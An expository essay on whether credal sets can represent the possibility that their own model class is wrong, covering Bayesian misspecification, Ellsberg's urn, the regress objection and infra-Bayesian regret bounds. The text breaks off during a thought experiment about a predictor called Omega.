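# Whether a credal set can represent the possibility that its own model class is wrong

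## Credal sets and wrong model classes: the background

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that represents the beliefs of an agent who does not trust any single distribution. Such an agent may hold only that the chance of rain is between 30% and 60%, rather than giving a single figure such as 50%. The philosopher Isaac Levi coined the term, and the statistician Peter Walley set out much of the mathematics in a 1991 book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) lists uses in statistics, engineering, economics, psychology and physics, and some AI researchers now build theories of learning on credal sets.

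A credal set lets an agent admit that it does not know the odds, but the truth may lie outside the set. To see why that matters, we start with the agent that credal sets were meant to improve on, the Bayesian with a single prior.

### One prior and a wrong model class

An agent's outcome space, Ω, is the set of all observations that its model allows. For one coin toss, Ω has two outcomes, and for twenty tosses it has 2²⁰ sequences, just over a million. A probability distribution on Ω assigns each outcome a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. The agent's model class is the set of distributions it considers. For example, "every coin with some fixed bias" is a model class with one distribution for each bias between 0 and 1.

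A Bayesian agent also has a prior w, which spreads its confidence over the members of the class. When evidence E arrives, the agent changes these weights by Bayes' rule:

w(m | E) = w(m) · m(E) / Σ w(m′) · m′(E)

Here m(E) is the probability of the evidence under model m, and the sum runs over every model m′ in the class (for a continuous class it becomes an integral). The rule compares models only with one another, so a model gains weight when it predicted the evidence better than the others did, even if all of them predicted it badly. A model whose initial weight is zero keeps that weight whatever the evidence.

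Laplace's rule of succession illustrates the second point. An agent that thinks all biases of a coin are equally likely, and has seen h heads in N tosses, gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(N + 2) on the next toss. Laplace counted 1,826,213 sunrises since the creation and calculated a 1 in 1,826,215 chance that the sun would not rise the next day. But the uniform prior gives zero probability to a bias of exactly 1, so the claim that the sun always rises still has probability zero after any number of sunrises, as Hutter observes in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*.

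Realizability is the assumption that the model class contains a true hypothesis. If it holds and the prior gives that hypothesis any positive weight, then by a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, the agent's predictions will eventually match the truth. The model class is misspecified if it does not contain the true distribution, and the theorem does not apply in that case.

How bad this gets depends on the case. Suppose the coin alternates strictly between heads and tails. Laplace's rule settles at 1/2, which misses the pattern but is as close as a fixed bias can come. Gelb gives a worse case in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, where each run is twice as long as the last: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on. After 31 tosses the agent has seen 21 heads and gives heads a probability of 22/33, or 2/3. The next 32 tosses all land tails, and it takes 11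 of them for the agent's probability for heads to fall to 1/2. By the end of the run that probability is 22/65, or about 1/3, and the next 64 tosses all land heads.

More data does not help. After 2,047 tosses, the agent is almost certain that the bias is within about three percentage points of 2/3. After another 2,048 tosses, all tails, it is just as certain that the bias is close to 1/3.

A different prior over biases would not help either. Beliefs of this type are exchangeable, meaning that the order of the tosses does not affect the probability of a sequence. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* states a theorem, which de Finetti proved for sequences with two outcomes, that under exchangeable beliefs the relative frequency and the predicted probability converge to the same limit with probability one. In the doubling sequence, the frequency of heads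 keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3, so it never converges. The agent therefore gave the set of all such sequences probability zero before the first toss, whatever its prior over biases.

*Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) recounts how de Finetti used the same theorem to explain why a statistician who estimates the chance of heads by the observed frequency ends up agreeing with the Bayesian. Both go wrong on the doubling sequence.

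Gelb expects misspecification to be normal for any agent in the physical world, because an agent cannot write down a hypothesis more complex than itself, and the world that contains it is more complex. Gelb quotes Vanessa Kosoy, who founded infra-Bayesian learning (a theory in which credal sets serve as hypotheses), on the "dogmatic belief" of Bayesian agents that the world is computationally simple. A commenter objected that a learner can identify a process without simulating it. For example, one can tell whether a black box computes the largest clique in a graph or the largest independent set, both very hard problems, by giving it a fully connected graph and checking the output. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that no class people can both specify and learn from is likely to contain an exact description of the universe. That seems right about the universe, but less obviously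 right about a simple system such as a coin.

### Knowing the odds and not knowing them

Credal sets owe much of their appeal to a different worry, that numerical probabilities cannot represent every kind of uncertainty. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for the kind they can represent and reserved "uncertainty" for the rest. Many later theorists doubted that this distinction affected behaviour. Ellsberg (1961) responded in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* by describing choices in which it does.

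In the best-known of them, an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and a player chooses between bets that pay 1 or nothing:

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| II | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| III | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| IV | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer I to II and also IV to III. Let r, b and y be the probabilities of the three colours. If the player maximizes expected value, the first preference requires r > b. The second requires b + y > r + y, and therefore b > r, so no single distribution satisfies both.

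Unlike a single distribution, a set of distributions can reproduce the choices that Ellsberg described. Let the set contain every distribution with r = 1/3, b between 0 and 2/3, and y = 2/3 − b. The last column of the table gives the lowest expected value of each bet over this set, and a player who ranks the bets by these values makes exactly those choices.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the pattern robust among many experimental subjects but cites experiments that found it less common than people usually suppose. It also reports a rival explanation from Al-Najjar and Weinstein, that players suspect whoever offers the bet has some advantage over them. Ellsberg himself thought that people act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest, not that they expect the worst.

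Another argument for sets does not depend on how people bet. An agent that knows only the range of a quantity cannot avoid committing itself to more by choosing a uniform distribution. Bradley (2019), in *Imprecise Probabilities*, gives the standard reason with an example from climate modelling. The speed at which ice falls through a cloud is inversely related to how long it stays there, so an agent that adopts a uniform distribution for one is committed to a non-uniform distribution for the other.

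### Credal sets defined

A credal set K is a closed, convex set of probability distributions on Ω. "Closed" means that K includes its boundary, so the minima below exist. "Convex" means that K contains every mixture of its members. Adding the mixtures doesn't change the lowest expected value of any bet, because a bet's expected value under a mixture is never below its lowest expected value under the distributions being mixed.

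The lower and upper probability of an event A are the smallest and the largest probability that members of K give it:

L(A) = min { p(A) : p ∈ K }

U(A) = max { p(A) : p ∈ K } = 1 − L(not A)

A bet f pays f(ω) if the outcome is ω. Its lower expectation is its expected value under the least favourable member:

L(f) = min { Σ p(ω) · f(ω) : p ∈ K }

Miranda explains in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* that in Walley's theory L(f) is also a price, in that the agent will pay any amount below L(f) for the bet. The credal set and the lower expectations for all bets determine each other. Lower probabilities of events can carry less information. In Ellsberg's urn, for instance, the separate intervals for black and yellow don't show that the two probabilities always add up to 2/3.

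Maximin is the rule of choosing the act whose worst expected value is highest. If act a yields the payoffs f_a, the agent picks the a that achieves

max over a of L(f_a)

To learn, the agent applies the generalized Bayes' rule, which conditions every member of the set on the evidence:

K given E = { p(· | E) : p ∈ K }

The rule requires L(E) > 0, which ensures that every member of the credal set gives E a positive probability. Equivalently, the new lower expectation of f is the only number μ for which L(1_E · (f − μ)) = 0, where 1_E equals 1 if E happens and 0 otherwise. This μ is the price at which buying f has a lower expectation of zero, if the purchase is cancelled when E does not happen.

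Miranda illustrates the rule with a race between three horses. The first horse's lower probability of winning is 0.1. We then learn that the third horse will not run. Any member of the credal set that assigns 0.1 to the first horse can assign at most 0.4 to the second, so the first horse's lower probability becomes 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4), or 0.2.

At the far end lies the vacuous set, which contains every distribution on the outcome space:

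K = Δ(Ω), so that L(f) = min { f(ω) : ω ∈ Ω }

The vacuous set contains every distribution on Ω, so every event that is neither impossible nor certain has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1. Some members give the evidence probability zero, so the condition L(E) > 0 fails for any evidence that was not certain to arrive. Conditioning the remaining members produces every distribution compatible with the evidence. The agent can therefore rule out what the evidence contradicts, but it learns nothing about what comes next. Lecture slides from NC State (2022) state that, in statistical inference, a vacuous prior leads to a vacuous posterior.

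### A coin with a chance between 0.4 and 0.6

Suppose an agent believes that each toss of a coin, given the tosses before it, has a chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6. Its credal set contains every distribution on sequences that respects these limits, including distributions where the chance drifts over time or depends on the previous toss, such as 0.4 after each head and 0.6 after each tail.

A bet that pays 1 on heads has a maximin value of 0.4 under this set. The agent buys the bet at any price below 0.4, sells it at any price above 0.6, and does neither between those prices. A bet that pays 1 on tails is also worth 0.4. The two bets together are worth 1, since one of them must pay, so lower expectations are not additive. Under the vacuous set, each bet is worth 0.

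Now the agent watches 20 tosses, and 16 land heads. Every member of its set gives every sequence of 20 tosses a positive probability (at least 0.4²⁰, about one in 91 million), so the generalized Bayes' rule applies. The interval for the next toss doesn't change, because every member puts the chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6 whatever has happened before, and updating never revises those limits. The bet on heads is still worth 0.4 to this agent and 0 to the agent with the vacuous set.

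### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

Economists distinguish three kinds of uncertainty that an agent in this position may face. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) sets out this division, which goes back to *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification* (Hansen and Marinacci, 2016). Risk is uncertainty about outcomes under one fully specified distribution, as when the coin is known to be fair but nobody knows how it will land. Ambiguity is uncertainty about which member of a set of distributions is correct, assuming that one of them is. An agent faces ambiguity if it is sure only that the probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. Misspecification is the possibility that no member of the set is correct, as when the coin in fact lands heads 80% of the time.

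Formenti treats ambiguity and misspecification as different attitudes of an agent towards its own models. Under ambiguity, the agent is committed to the view that its beliefs would settle on some member of the class if it had enough of the right information. Under misspecification, it doesn't make that commitment. Gelb's agent became certain of one bias and then of another, so it would have been better off not making the commitment.

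Hansen and Sargent (2022), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, distinguish doubt about the prior over a family of models from doubt about the likelihoods, the probabilities that each model gives to the data. For the doubling runs, the likelihoods are wrong, because every model in the class treats the tosses as independent.

Maximin prepares only for the worst member of the set, not for the possibility that every member is wrong. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, show that an agent which applies maximin only to the models it has posited is "misspecification neutral": it may suspect that all of them are wrong, but the suspicion doesn't affect its choices. Making the set larger helps only up to a point. Hansen and Marinacci observe that if the agent knew exactly how its models failed, it would presumably repair them, and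 if it allows for too many kinds of failure, it may find little of value to say about the decision. The vacuous set, with its price of 0 for a bet on either side of the coin, is the extreme case of allowing for too much.

People adopted credal sets to express ambiguity. Can a credal set also express the possibility that none of its members is right?

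## The regress objection: a set of distributions is also a model

According to the regress objection, a credal set cannot represent the possibility that its own model class is wrong, because the set is itself a model and the truth may lie outside it. The argument has six steps.

1. An agent should not rely on a single distribution if its evidence leaves open that the distribution is wrong.
2. Every credal set except the vacuous one leaves out some distributions on Ω, and no credal set covers outcomes that Ω does not list.
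3. The agent's evidence usually leaves open that the truth is among the things left out.
4. The agent's prices, choices and updates depend only on the members of the set, so they stay the same whether or not the agent suspects that the truth lies elsewhere.
5. An agent that gave up its single distribution for the reason in step 1 therefore has the same reason to give up its set.
6. Any larger or more elaborate model that it adopts instead is again a definite model, and steps 2 to 4 apply to it too.

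The only way out seems to be the vacuous set, and an agent with that set learns nothing about what comes next.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a shorter version of the objection as a problem about vagueness: someone who objects to precise degrees of belief should not be content with a set that has precise boundaries. This version concerns only how well the set describes the agent's beliefs. The six steps also concern whether the set includes the truth, which it could leave out even if it described the agent's beliefs perfectly.

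### What a credal set can leave out

The simplest case is a missing distribution. Suppose each toss in the coin example really has an 80% chance of heads, independently of the others. This is a valid distribution on Ω, but the agent excluded it by capping the chance of heads at 0.6. The upper probability of 16 or more heads in 20 tosses is about 5%, which comes from the member that sets the chance at 0.6 on every toss. The true probability is about 63%, so the agent mistakes an ordinary result for a lucky streak.

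A missing outcome is harder to repair. A coin can land on its edge or roll down a drain, but Ω contains only sequences of heads and tails. Every distribution on Ω gives those sequences a total probability of 1, so adding more distributions doesn't help, and even the vacuous set, which contains them all, can't represent the edge. The lower expectation of a bet on the edge is undefined rather than 0.

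Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, accepts that nobody finds the finest possible list of outcomes. An inquirer works with the alternatives of interest and assumes that the old judgements will extend consistently to any longer list. This assumption is reasonable for a coin that occasionally lands on its edge. But the judgements can be extended only after somebody has thought of the new outcome, and the agent needed to allow for it before then.

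The last case is one of missing doubt. No member of K assigns a probability to "the true distribution is not in K", because that is a claim about the set and Ω contains only tosses. This gap matters because some events in Ω would be overwhelming evidence that the set is wrong, and the agent does have an opinion about those events.

### A proof that the agent is certain

Every distribution in the agent's set assigns probability zero to the event that, for some margin ε > 0, the frequency of heads stays above 0.6 + ε from some toss onwards.

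To prove it, take any member p. Let Xᵢ be 1 if toss i lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and let cᵢ be the chance p assigns to heads on toss i, given the earlier tosses. By the definition of the set, cᵢ is between 0.4 and 0.6. Let Dᵢ = Xᵢ − cᵢ. Whatever happened earlier, Dᵢ has expected value zero and variance cᵢ(1 − cᵢ), which is at most 1/4. Because earlier tosses never change the expected value of a later Dᵢ, the Dᵢ are uncorrelated and their variances add. The average of D₁, …, Dₙ therefore has a variance of at most 1/(4n).

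The frequency of heads in n tosses is the average of the cᵢ plus the average of the Dᵢ. The first average is at most 0.6, so the frequency can exceed 0.6 + ε only if the second exceeds ε. Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability of such a deviation to the variance divided by ε²:

p(frequency after n tosses > 0.6 + ε) ≤ 1/(4nε²)

The probability that the frequency stays above 0.6 + ε from toss N onwards is at most the bound for every n ≥ N. The bound shrinks to zero as n grows, so this probability is zero for each N and ε. "The frequency settles above 0.6" means that the frequency stays above 0.6 + ε from toss N onwards for some N = 1, 2, 3, … and some ε = 1/10, 1/100, 1/1000, …. This is a countable union of events with probability zero, so its probability is also zero.

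Since p was an arbitrary member, the upper probability of the event is 0, and the agent would sell a ticket on it for any price above zero. Seeing 16 heads in 20 tosses, or 16,000 in 20,000, doesn't change this, because updating never moves the limits and so the same proof applies.

### Certainty about one's own forecasts

Bayesians with a single prior face a similar complaint. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid considered a forecaster who gives a probability of rain every day. The forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Dawid proved that a forecaster whose probabilities come from one distribution is certain of being well calibrated in the long run. The theorem covers any selection of days to check, as long as each day is chosen using only what the forecaster knew the day before. If the selection never ends, the gap between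 the average forecast and the actual frequency of rain on those days shrinks to zero with probability one under the forecaster's own distribution.

Applying this theorem to every member of the coin set shows that the agent has also ruled out a coin that strictly alternates between heads and tails, which the proof above does not show. Such a coin has an overall frequency of heads of 1/2, which is inside the agent's limits, but its frequency of heads among tosses that follow a tail is 1. Every member of the set gives probability one to this second frequency ending up between 0.4 and 0.6, if infinitely many tosses follow a tail.

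Dawid found the result troubling. Suppose that the maximum temperature has exceeded the forecaster's median on 80% of many days. The forecaster must attribute this to chance "however strong the evidence against him might be". This conflicts with what Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, the advice not to give probability zero to anything that could happen. The forecaster also cannot consistently correct the forecasts afterwards, because each one already reflects the past record. Dawid left open whether some distribution could calibrate itself using its own record, and Oakes (1985) showed that none can.

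Joseph Kadane defended the forecaster in a comment on Dawid's paper. He argued that to have such a distribution, the forecaster must already have anticipated every future observation and every new theory of the weather, and decided how to respond to each. Someone who had done that would have no reason to change anything later. But Kadane also thought the task was beyond human capability, which weakens his defence, because a forecaster who cannot list everything that might happen may have left out an outcome.

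Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, sharpened the complaint. An agent watches an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and has to judge whether it is periodic. The agent succeeds if its probability for "periodic" eventually stays on the correct side of one half. Belot calls a prior open-minded if, whatever the data so far, more data could still push that probability to either side. An adversary can make any agent with such a prior fail by showing it a repeating pattern until the probability is high, then irregular data until it is low, and so on forever. In a topological sense, the agent fails on nearly all sequences, because those on which it succeeds form a countable union of sets, each so thin that any finite run of data can be extended to one that no sequence in the set begins with. Yet every Bayesian agent assigns probability zero to its own failure. Belot grants that other methods also fail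 on such problems, but objects to the Bayesian agent's certainty of success, describing it as a kind of arrogance that Bayesian rationality makes mandatory.

Elga (2016), in *Bayesian Humility*, points out that Belot's argument doesn't apply to Bayesians who reject countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many separate events must sum to the probability of their union. The proof for the coin used this rule in its last step, so an agent who rejects it could give some probability to the frequency settling above 0.6. But rejecting the rule only affects claims about the infinite long run. The inequality for n tosses doesn't depend on it, and with ε = 0.1 the bound is 25/n. After 10,000 tosses, the upper probability of a frequency above 0.7 is at most 1 in 400, even though a coin with an 80% chance of heads is almost sure to produce such a frequency.

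In *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, Weatherson (2016) argues that a set of distributions can be more modest than its members if we judge the set as a whole. Weatherson's example is a set of priors for Belot's problem. Each prior is an equal mixture of "fair coin" and "periodic", but the priors differ in how they spread probability over the periodic sequences. If the data are all zeros, every member eventually becomes confident that the sequence is periodic. But at any given time, some members are still far from confident, so the set as a whole never becomes confident.

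Weatherson's argument works because the members of the set learn at different speeds. In the coin example, though, the bound 1/(4nε²) is the same for every member, so after n tosses they are all at least as sure as the bound requires. The set in that example therefore can't avoid Belot's charge, although Weatherson's argument shows that some credal sets can.

### Widening the set

If we widen the limits to include a coin with an 80% chance of heads, the same proof applies with the new upper limit in place of 0.6.

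| Limits on the chance of heads | Highest price for a bet on heads | Long-run frequencies ruled out in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 | below 0.4, above 0.6 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.2 | below 0.2, above 0.8 |
| 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.05 | below 0.05, above 0.95 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | none |

The set with limits of 0.2 and 0.8 does contain the true distribution. But the agent could not have known that these limits were wide enough, and they lower the price it will pay for any bet on heads, even when the coin is fair. Only the vacuous set, in the last row, excludes no distribution.

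### Probabilities over the set, and sets over those

Instead of widening the set, the agent might express doubt about its members by giving them probabilities. Let μ(p) be the probability that p is the right distribution. For a finite number of candidates, the probability of an event A is then

p\*(A) = Σ μ(p) · p(A)

The result, p\*, is a single distribution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an agent that decides by p\* no longer has imprecise probabilities in any real sense and cannot make Ellsberg's choices. An agent could use μ in another way that allows those choices, but that would depart from orthodox probability as much as credal sets do.

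In the coin example, the agent now puts half the weight on independent tosses with a 0.4 chance of heads and half on independent tosses with a 0.6 chance. Its buying and selling prices for a bet on heads are both 0.5. It can also learn from the tosses. Sixteen heads in 20 tosses favour the 0.6 coin by a factor of 1.5¹², about 130, which raises the agent's probability for heads to 0.598, but that probability can never pass 0.6, however long the run of heads.

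The reason is that a credal set is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. So p\* was in K from the start, and like every other member it gives probability zero to the frequency settling above 0.6. Spreading probability over the members of K expresses doubt about which of them is right, but not about whether K contains the right one. If the agent moved a tenth of the weight to a coin with an 80% chance of heads, p\* would give that event a probability of 0.1. But this would enlarge the agent's class, and the question of what the larger class leaves out would arise again.

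Higher levels collapse too. A probability over several versions of μ averages to one μ and then to one distribution. A set of several versions of μ yields a set of averages, and if μ covers only members of K, all of these averages lie in K. An agent that considers several credal sets and prepares for the worst member of the worst set might as well use the one credal set that they jointly span. Giving weights to credal sets, say λ to K₁ and 1 − λ to K₂, changes nothing either, because

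λ · L₁(f) + (1 − λ) · L₂(f) = min { Σ [λ · p(ω) + (1 − λ) · q(ω)] · f(ω) : p ∈ K₁, q ∈ K₂ }

The right-hand side is the lower expectation for an ordinary credal set, the set of all mixtures of one member from each. A contaminated set, which gives a small weight to the vacuous set, is an example. So for bets made before any evidence comes in, any finite number of layers built in these ways gives the same prices as a single credal set. Learning is less straightforward, since a layered model also needs a rule for shifting weight between its layers.

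### Why a vacuous prior stays vacuous

The vacuous set in the last row of the table places no limits on the tosses at all. A more moderate agent might grant that the coin has some fixed bias and be vacuous only about what it is. This agent doesn't learn either, as an example with two hypotheses shows. Let H₁ be a bias of 0.8 and H₂ a bias of 0.5, and let x be the prior probability of H₁. The 16 heads in 20 tosses are about 47 times as probable under H₁ as under H₂. Writing R for this ratio, Bayes' rule gives

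probability of H₁ given the evidence = R · x / (R · x + 1 − x)

A prior of 0.5 becomes 0.98, a prior of 0.01 becomes 0.32, and a prior of 0.0001 becomes 0.005. Every member with x strictly between 0 and 1 moves towards H₁. But the vacuous agent's set contains every x from 0 to 1, and for any final probability r, some member ends up exactly there, namely the one that started from

x = r / (r + R · (1 − r))

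More tosses make R larger, but the formula still has a solution for every r, so the interval for H₁ stays at [0, 1]. The failure is even easier to see when the set includes all biases. A member that puts all its probability on a bias of 0.01 gives heads a 1% chance on the next toss, after any evidence that contains both heads and tails. Another member does the same with a bias of 0.99, and there are others for biases as close to 0 and 1 as one likes.

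Peter Walley was not troubled by this problem. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he calls vacuous models "rather trivial" and says that priors close to vacuous can lead to reasonable conclusions. The coin example supports this. Laplace's rule of succession, (h + 1)/(N + 2), belongs to a family of rules (h + a)/(N + a + b), where a and b are positive. Each rule comes from a beta prior. Suppose the agent's set contains every beta prior with a + b = 2. Before the first toss, the probability of heads can be anything between 0 and 1. After 16 heads in 20 tosses, it lies between 16/22 and 18/22, or about 0.73 and 0.82, which is a good estimate for a coin whose true chance of heads is 0.8.

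The choice of 2 needs a justification, because the interval depends on it. With a + b = 100, the interval would run from 0.13 to 0.97, and with no limit on the sum it would not shrink at all. Susanna Rinard objects that any starting point which allows learning brings back the arbitrariness that credal sets were meant to avoid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the idea of dropping the members that gave the evidence an extremely low probability, but notes that it still has to be worked out. It also reports that Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, finds the problem quite general.

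The beta priors don't end the regress either. They are all exchangeable, so this agent learns a coin's bias very well but, by de Finetti's theorem, is certain that it will never see a sequence like the doubling runs.

### Levi: a set of permissible distributions

Saying that the truth lies outside the set assumes that the members are candidates for the truth. Levi rejects what he calls the black box reading, on which an agent really has one precise distribution and the set lists hypotheses about what it is. On Levi's own reading, the agent may use any member of the set to calculate expected values, and the members are "not … a set of possibly true hypotheses" about one right distribution. Levi was arguing against Bayesians who took imprecision for a lack of self-knowledge, but the point also applies here, since a set cannot be false if its members are not candidates for the truth.

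We can test the reply because Levi's theory still tells the agent what to do. An option is E-admissible if it has the highest expected value under at least one permissible distribution, and a rational agent chooses only among such options. Suppose someone offers the coin agent 0.65 for a ticket that pays 1 on heads. Every distribution in the set puts the chance of heads at 0.6 or less, so selling has an expected profit of at least 0.05 under all of them. Refusing is therefore not E-admissible, and Levi's agent has to sell. If heads in fact comes up 80% of the time and the offer is repeated, the agent loses 0.15 per toss on average, and updating by the generalized Bayes' rule never leads it to stop selling.

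A set that isn't false can evidently still be a bad one to act on. Levi also has standards for what belongs in the set, and says an agent should refuse to give a precise probability when its evidence doesn't warrant one. One can then ask whether the evidence warranted stopping at 0.6, which repeats the regress objection with "warranted" in place of "true".

### Lyon: vague boundaries

Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, denies that we should take the boundary so literally. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, "about 30" of them black and the rest red or blue. No exact interval seems right for someone's confidence that a ball drawn at random is blue, because the evidence itself is vague, and Lyon thinks most evidence is like this. On this view, a credal set is an imperfect model of a vague state of mind, just as two lines of latitude imperfectly but usefully describe where a lake begins and ends.

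Lyon also describes the fuzzy credal set, to which distributions belong to a degree between 0 and 1. A smooth curve that peaks near 0.8 represents Lyon's own confidence in rain better than the interval from 0.7 to 0.9 does. But the curve is precise too, and Lyon admits to having no grounds for choosing it over a very slightly different one. Lyon concludes that no model of belief is exact and that none has to be.

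This takes care of the complaint about precise boundaries but not of the coin. If the degree of membership falls to zero at a chance of 0.7, the true distribution is as absent as before. If it never reaches zero, no distribution is missing, but the agent needs a rule that turns degrees into choices. Counting every distribution with a positive degree would give the vacuous set, and a cut-off at some higher degree would restore a hard boundary. (A penalty that grows with distance from the set would be another such rule.)

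Lyon also responds to the learning problem. An agent whose beliefs are modeled by a fuzzy set can learn even while some probability values stay at 0 and 1, because most of the curve can move. This doesn't help an agent in total ignorance, whose curve is flat and stays flat. Lyon suggests that an agent with no evidence should have no degree of belief, so there is nothing to model until some evidence arrives. The suggestion depends on the principle that the character of a belief should match the character of the evidence for it, which Lyon assumes without argument.

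### Stopping where it makes no difference

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends that an agent add levels of uncertainty only as far as the problem requires. Similarly, someone calculating the path of a cannonball can ignore the moon, someone calculating the tides cannot, and both can ignore Venus. An experiment by Lyon gives some evidence that one extra level is worth having. Among 350 people, giving more weight to those who stated narrower intervals made the group's combined forecasts more accurate. The Brier score, a measure of squared error, improved by about 5% when interval midpoints were used as the forecasts.

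An agent can usefully test its decisions by varying its set and seeing whether they change. The coin agent buys a ticket on heads at 0.3, and would still buy if the lower limit were 0.35 instead of 0.4. Its sale at 0.65 is more fragile, since it would no longer sell if the upper limit were 0.7. But few decisions would stay the same however much the set was widened, because under the vacuous set the agent accepts only bets that cannot lose money. Somebody has to judge how much widening to take seriously, and the set contains no information about that.

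Whether the regress is vicious depends on what the set is for. An agent can act on a credal set without first justifying it by a larger one, just as people can use a map without a second map of its errors. The regress therefore does no harm in choosing and betting, as long as the set is good enough. It is vicious if the agent wants the set to express the possibility that the set itself is wrong, because each new level needs another level to express that possibility.

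### Does the objection count more against sets than against single priors?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jon Williamson has argued that we should get off this "uncertainty escalator" at a single precise probability. The encyclopedia replies that his argument assumes a view of beliefs as betting rates, and that credal sets can represent things that single distributions cannot, such as suspended judgement.

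A credal set gives an event upper probability zero only if every member gives it probability zero, so an event that one member rules out may still be possible under the set. An agent that replaces its set with one of the members therefore becomes certain of at least as much as before, and usually more.

Laplace's uniform prior, which is outside the set, does much better than the set on this coin. It gives a probability of 0.4 to the frequency settling above 0.6, which the coin agent considers impossible, and after 16 heads in 20 it puts the chance of heads at 17/22, or 0.77. It does worse on some other coins, such as one whose chance of heads switches between 0.4 and 0.6 in runs that double in length, so that the frequency swings forever between about 0.47 and 0.53. One member of the coin set describes this process exactly, while Laplace's prior gives such a swing probability zero.

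The regress objection is a bigger problem for advocates of credal sets than for Bayesians who accept some arbitrariness in their priors. Many of these advocates reject single priors because any precise number would be arbitrary, but limits such as 0.4 and 0.6 are arbitrary too. The argument for sets from Ellsberg's urn doesn't depend on that reason for rejecting single priors.

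## Infra-Bayesian learning: hypotheses that describe only part of the world

In infra-Bayesian learning, an agent has many credal sets instead of one and learns from experience which to rely on. Each credal set is a hypothesis, which is true if the set contains the real distribution. For example, the hypothesis that the chance of heads is between 0.7 and 0.9 is true of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, even though it doesn't specify the exact chance.

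In the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy described the theory's purpose as analysing learning agents whose hypothesis class may not contain the environment. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy, 2020) proposes assuming only that the environment has some easily computed properties that the agent can exploit. Its example is a sequence of bits in which every other bit is 0. The matching credal set contains every distribution with this property, including those in which the remaining bits follow a pattern too complex for the agent to compute. The agent can bet on the bits that are always 0 without taking a view on the rest.

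Complete descriptions also cause a problem when learners play against each other, as Kosoy and Pathak explain in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026). Suppose each of two players assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may lie outside it, and a player who adopts such a strategy makes the other player's assumption false. Finding a general and natural class that avoids this is still an open problem.

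### The agent, nature and regret

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) models learning as a series of rounds. In each round the agent chooses an action a, sees an observation o from a fixed list O, and receives a reward r(a, o) between 0 and 1. A hypothesis M assigns a credal set M(a) of distributions over O to each action. "Nature", meaning whatever produces the observations, may use any distribution in M(a). Its choice may change from round to round and depend on everything that has happened so far.

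Let θ be the true environment, so that θ(h)(a) is the real distribution of the next observation after history h and action a. The environment is consistent with M, in symbols θ ⊨ M, if

θ(h)(a) ∈ M(a) for every history h and every action a

The worst expected reward of an action under M is

f^M(a) = min { E_μ[r(a, o)] : μ ∈ M(a) }

and the maximin value of M is the highest f^M(a) that any action achieves. The regret of a policy π over T rounds is the most by which its expected total reward can fall short of T times this value:

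REG(π, M, T) = max over θ ⊨ M of ( T · max_a f^M(a) − E[Σ r(a_t, o_t)] )

An agent with low regret earns nearly as much as it could have guaranteed itself if it had known from the start that M was true. The agent learns the class if, for every M in the class, its regret grows more slowly than T, so that its average regret per round shrinks to zero.

The coin agent in the previous section kept selling tickets that pay 1 on heads for 0.65 each, and lost 0.15 per toss on average because the coin landed heads 80% of the time. Suppose it may now also buy such a ticket at that price, or refuse to trade. The table shows the worst expected profit from each action under three hypotheses. (Profits can be negative, but rescaling them to lie between 0 and 1 changes only the units.)

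| Chance of heads | Sell | Refuse | Buy | Maximin value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 to 1 | −0.35 | 0 | −0.65 | 0 |

With only the hypothesis "0.4 to 0.6", the agent keeps selling. If its class also contains "0.7 to 0.9", it can learn to do better. Getting 16 or more heads in 20 tosses has a probability of at most about 5% under "0.4 to 0.6", but between 24% and 96% under "0.7 to 0.9". The real coin is consistent with "0.7 to 0.9", so an agent with low regret averages a profit of at least 0.05 per toss in the long run, even without a hypothesis that puts the chance of heads at exactly 80%. If it always buys, it averages 0.15.

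More than one hypothesis can be true at once. The hypothesis "0.6 to 1" is also true of this coin, but it doesn't guarantee a profit from buying at 0.65. Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret on the whole class earns, on average, at least roughly as much as the best guarantee among the true hypotheses.

### Bob, Ingrid and a predictor

Nature's freedom to respond matters most when something in the environment can predict the agent. In a thought experiment, a powerful predictor called Omega has two yes-or-no questions, and each of the four combinations of answers has probability 1/4. Omega asks the agent one of the questions. The agent can bet on yes, bet on no or refuse to bet, and it wins $1.10 if right and loses $1 if wrong.

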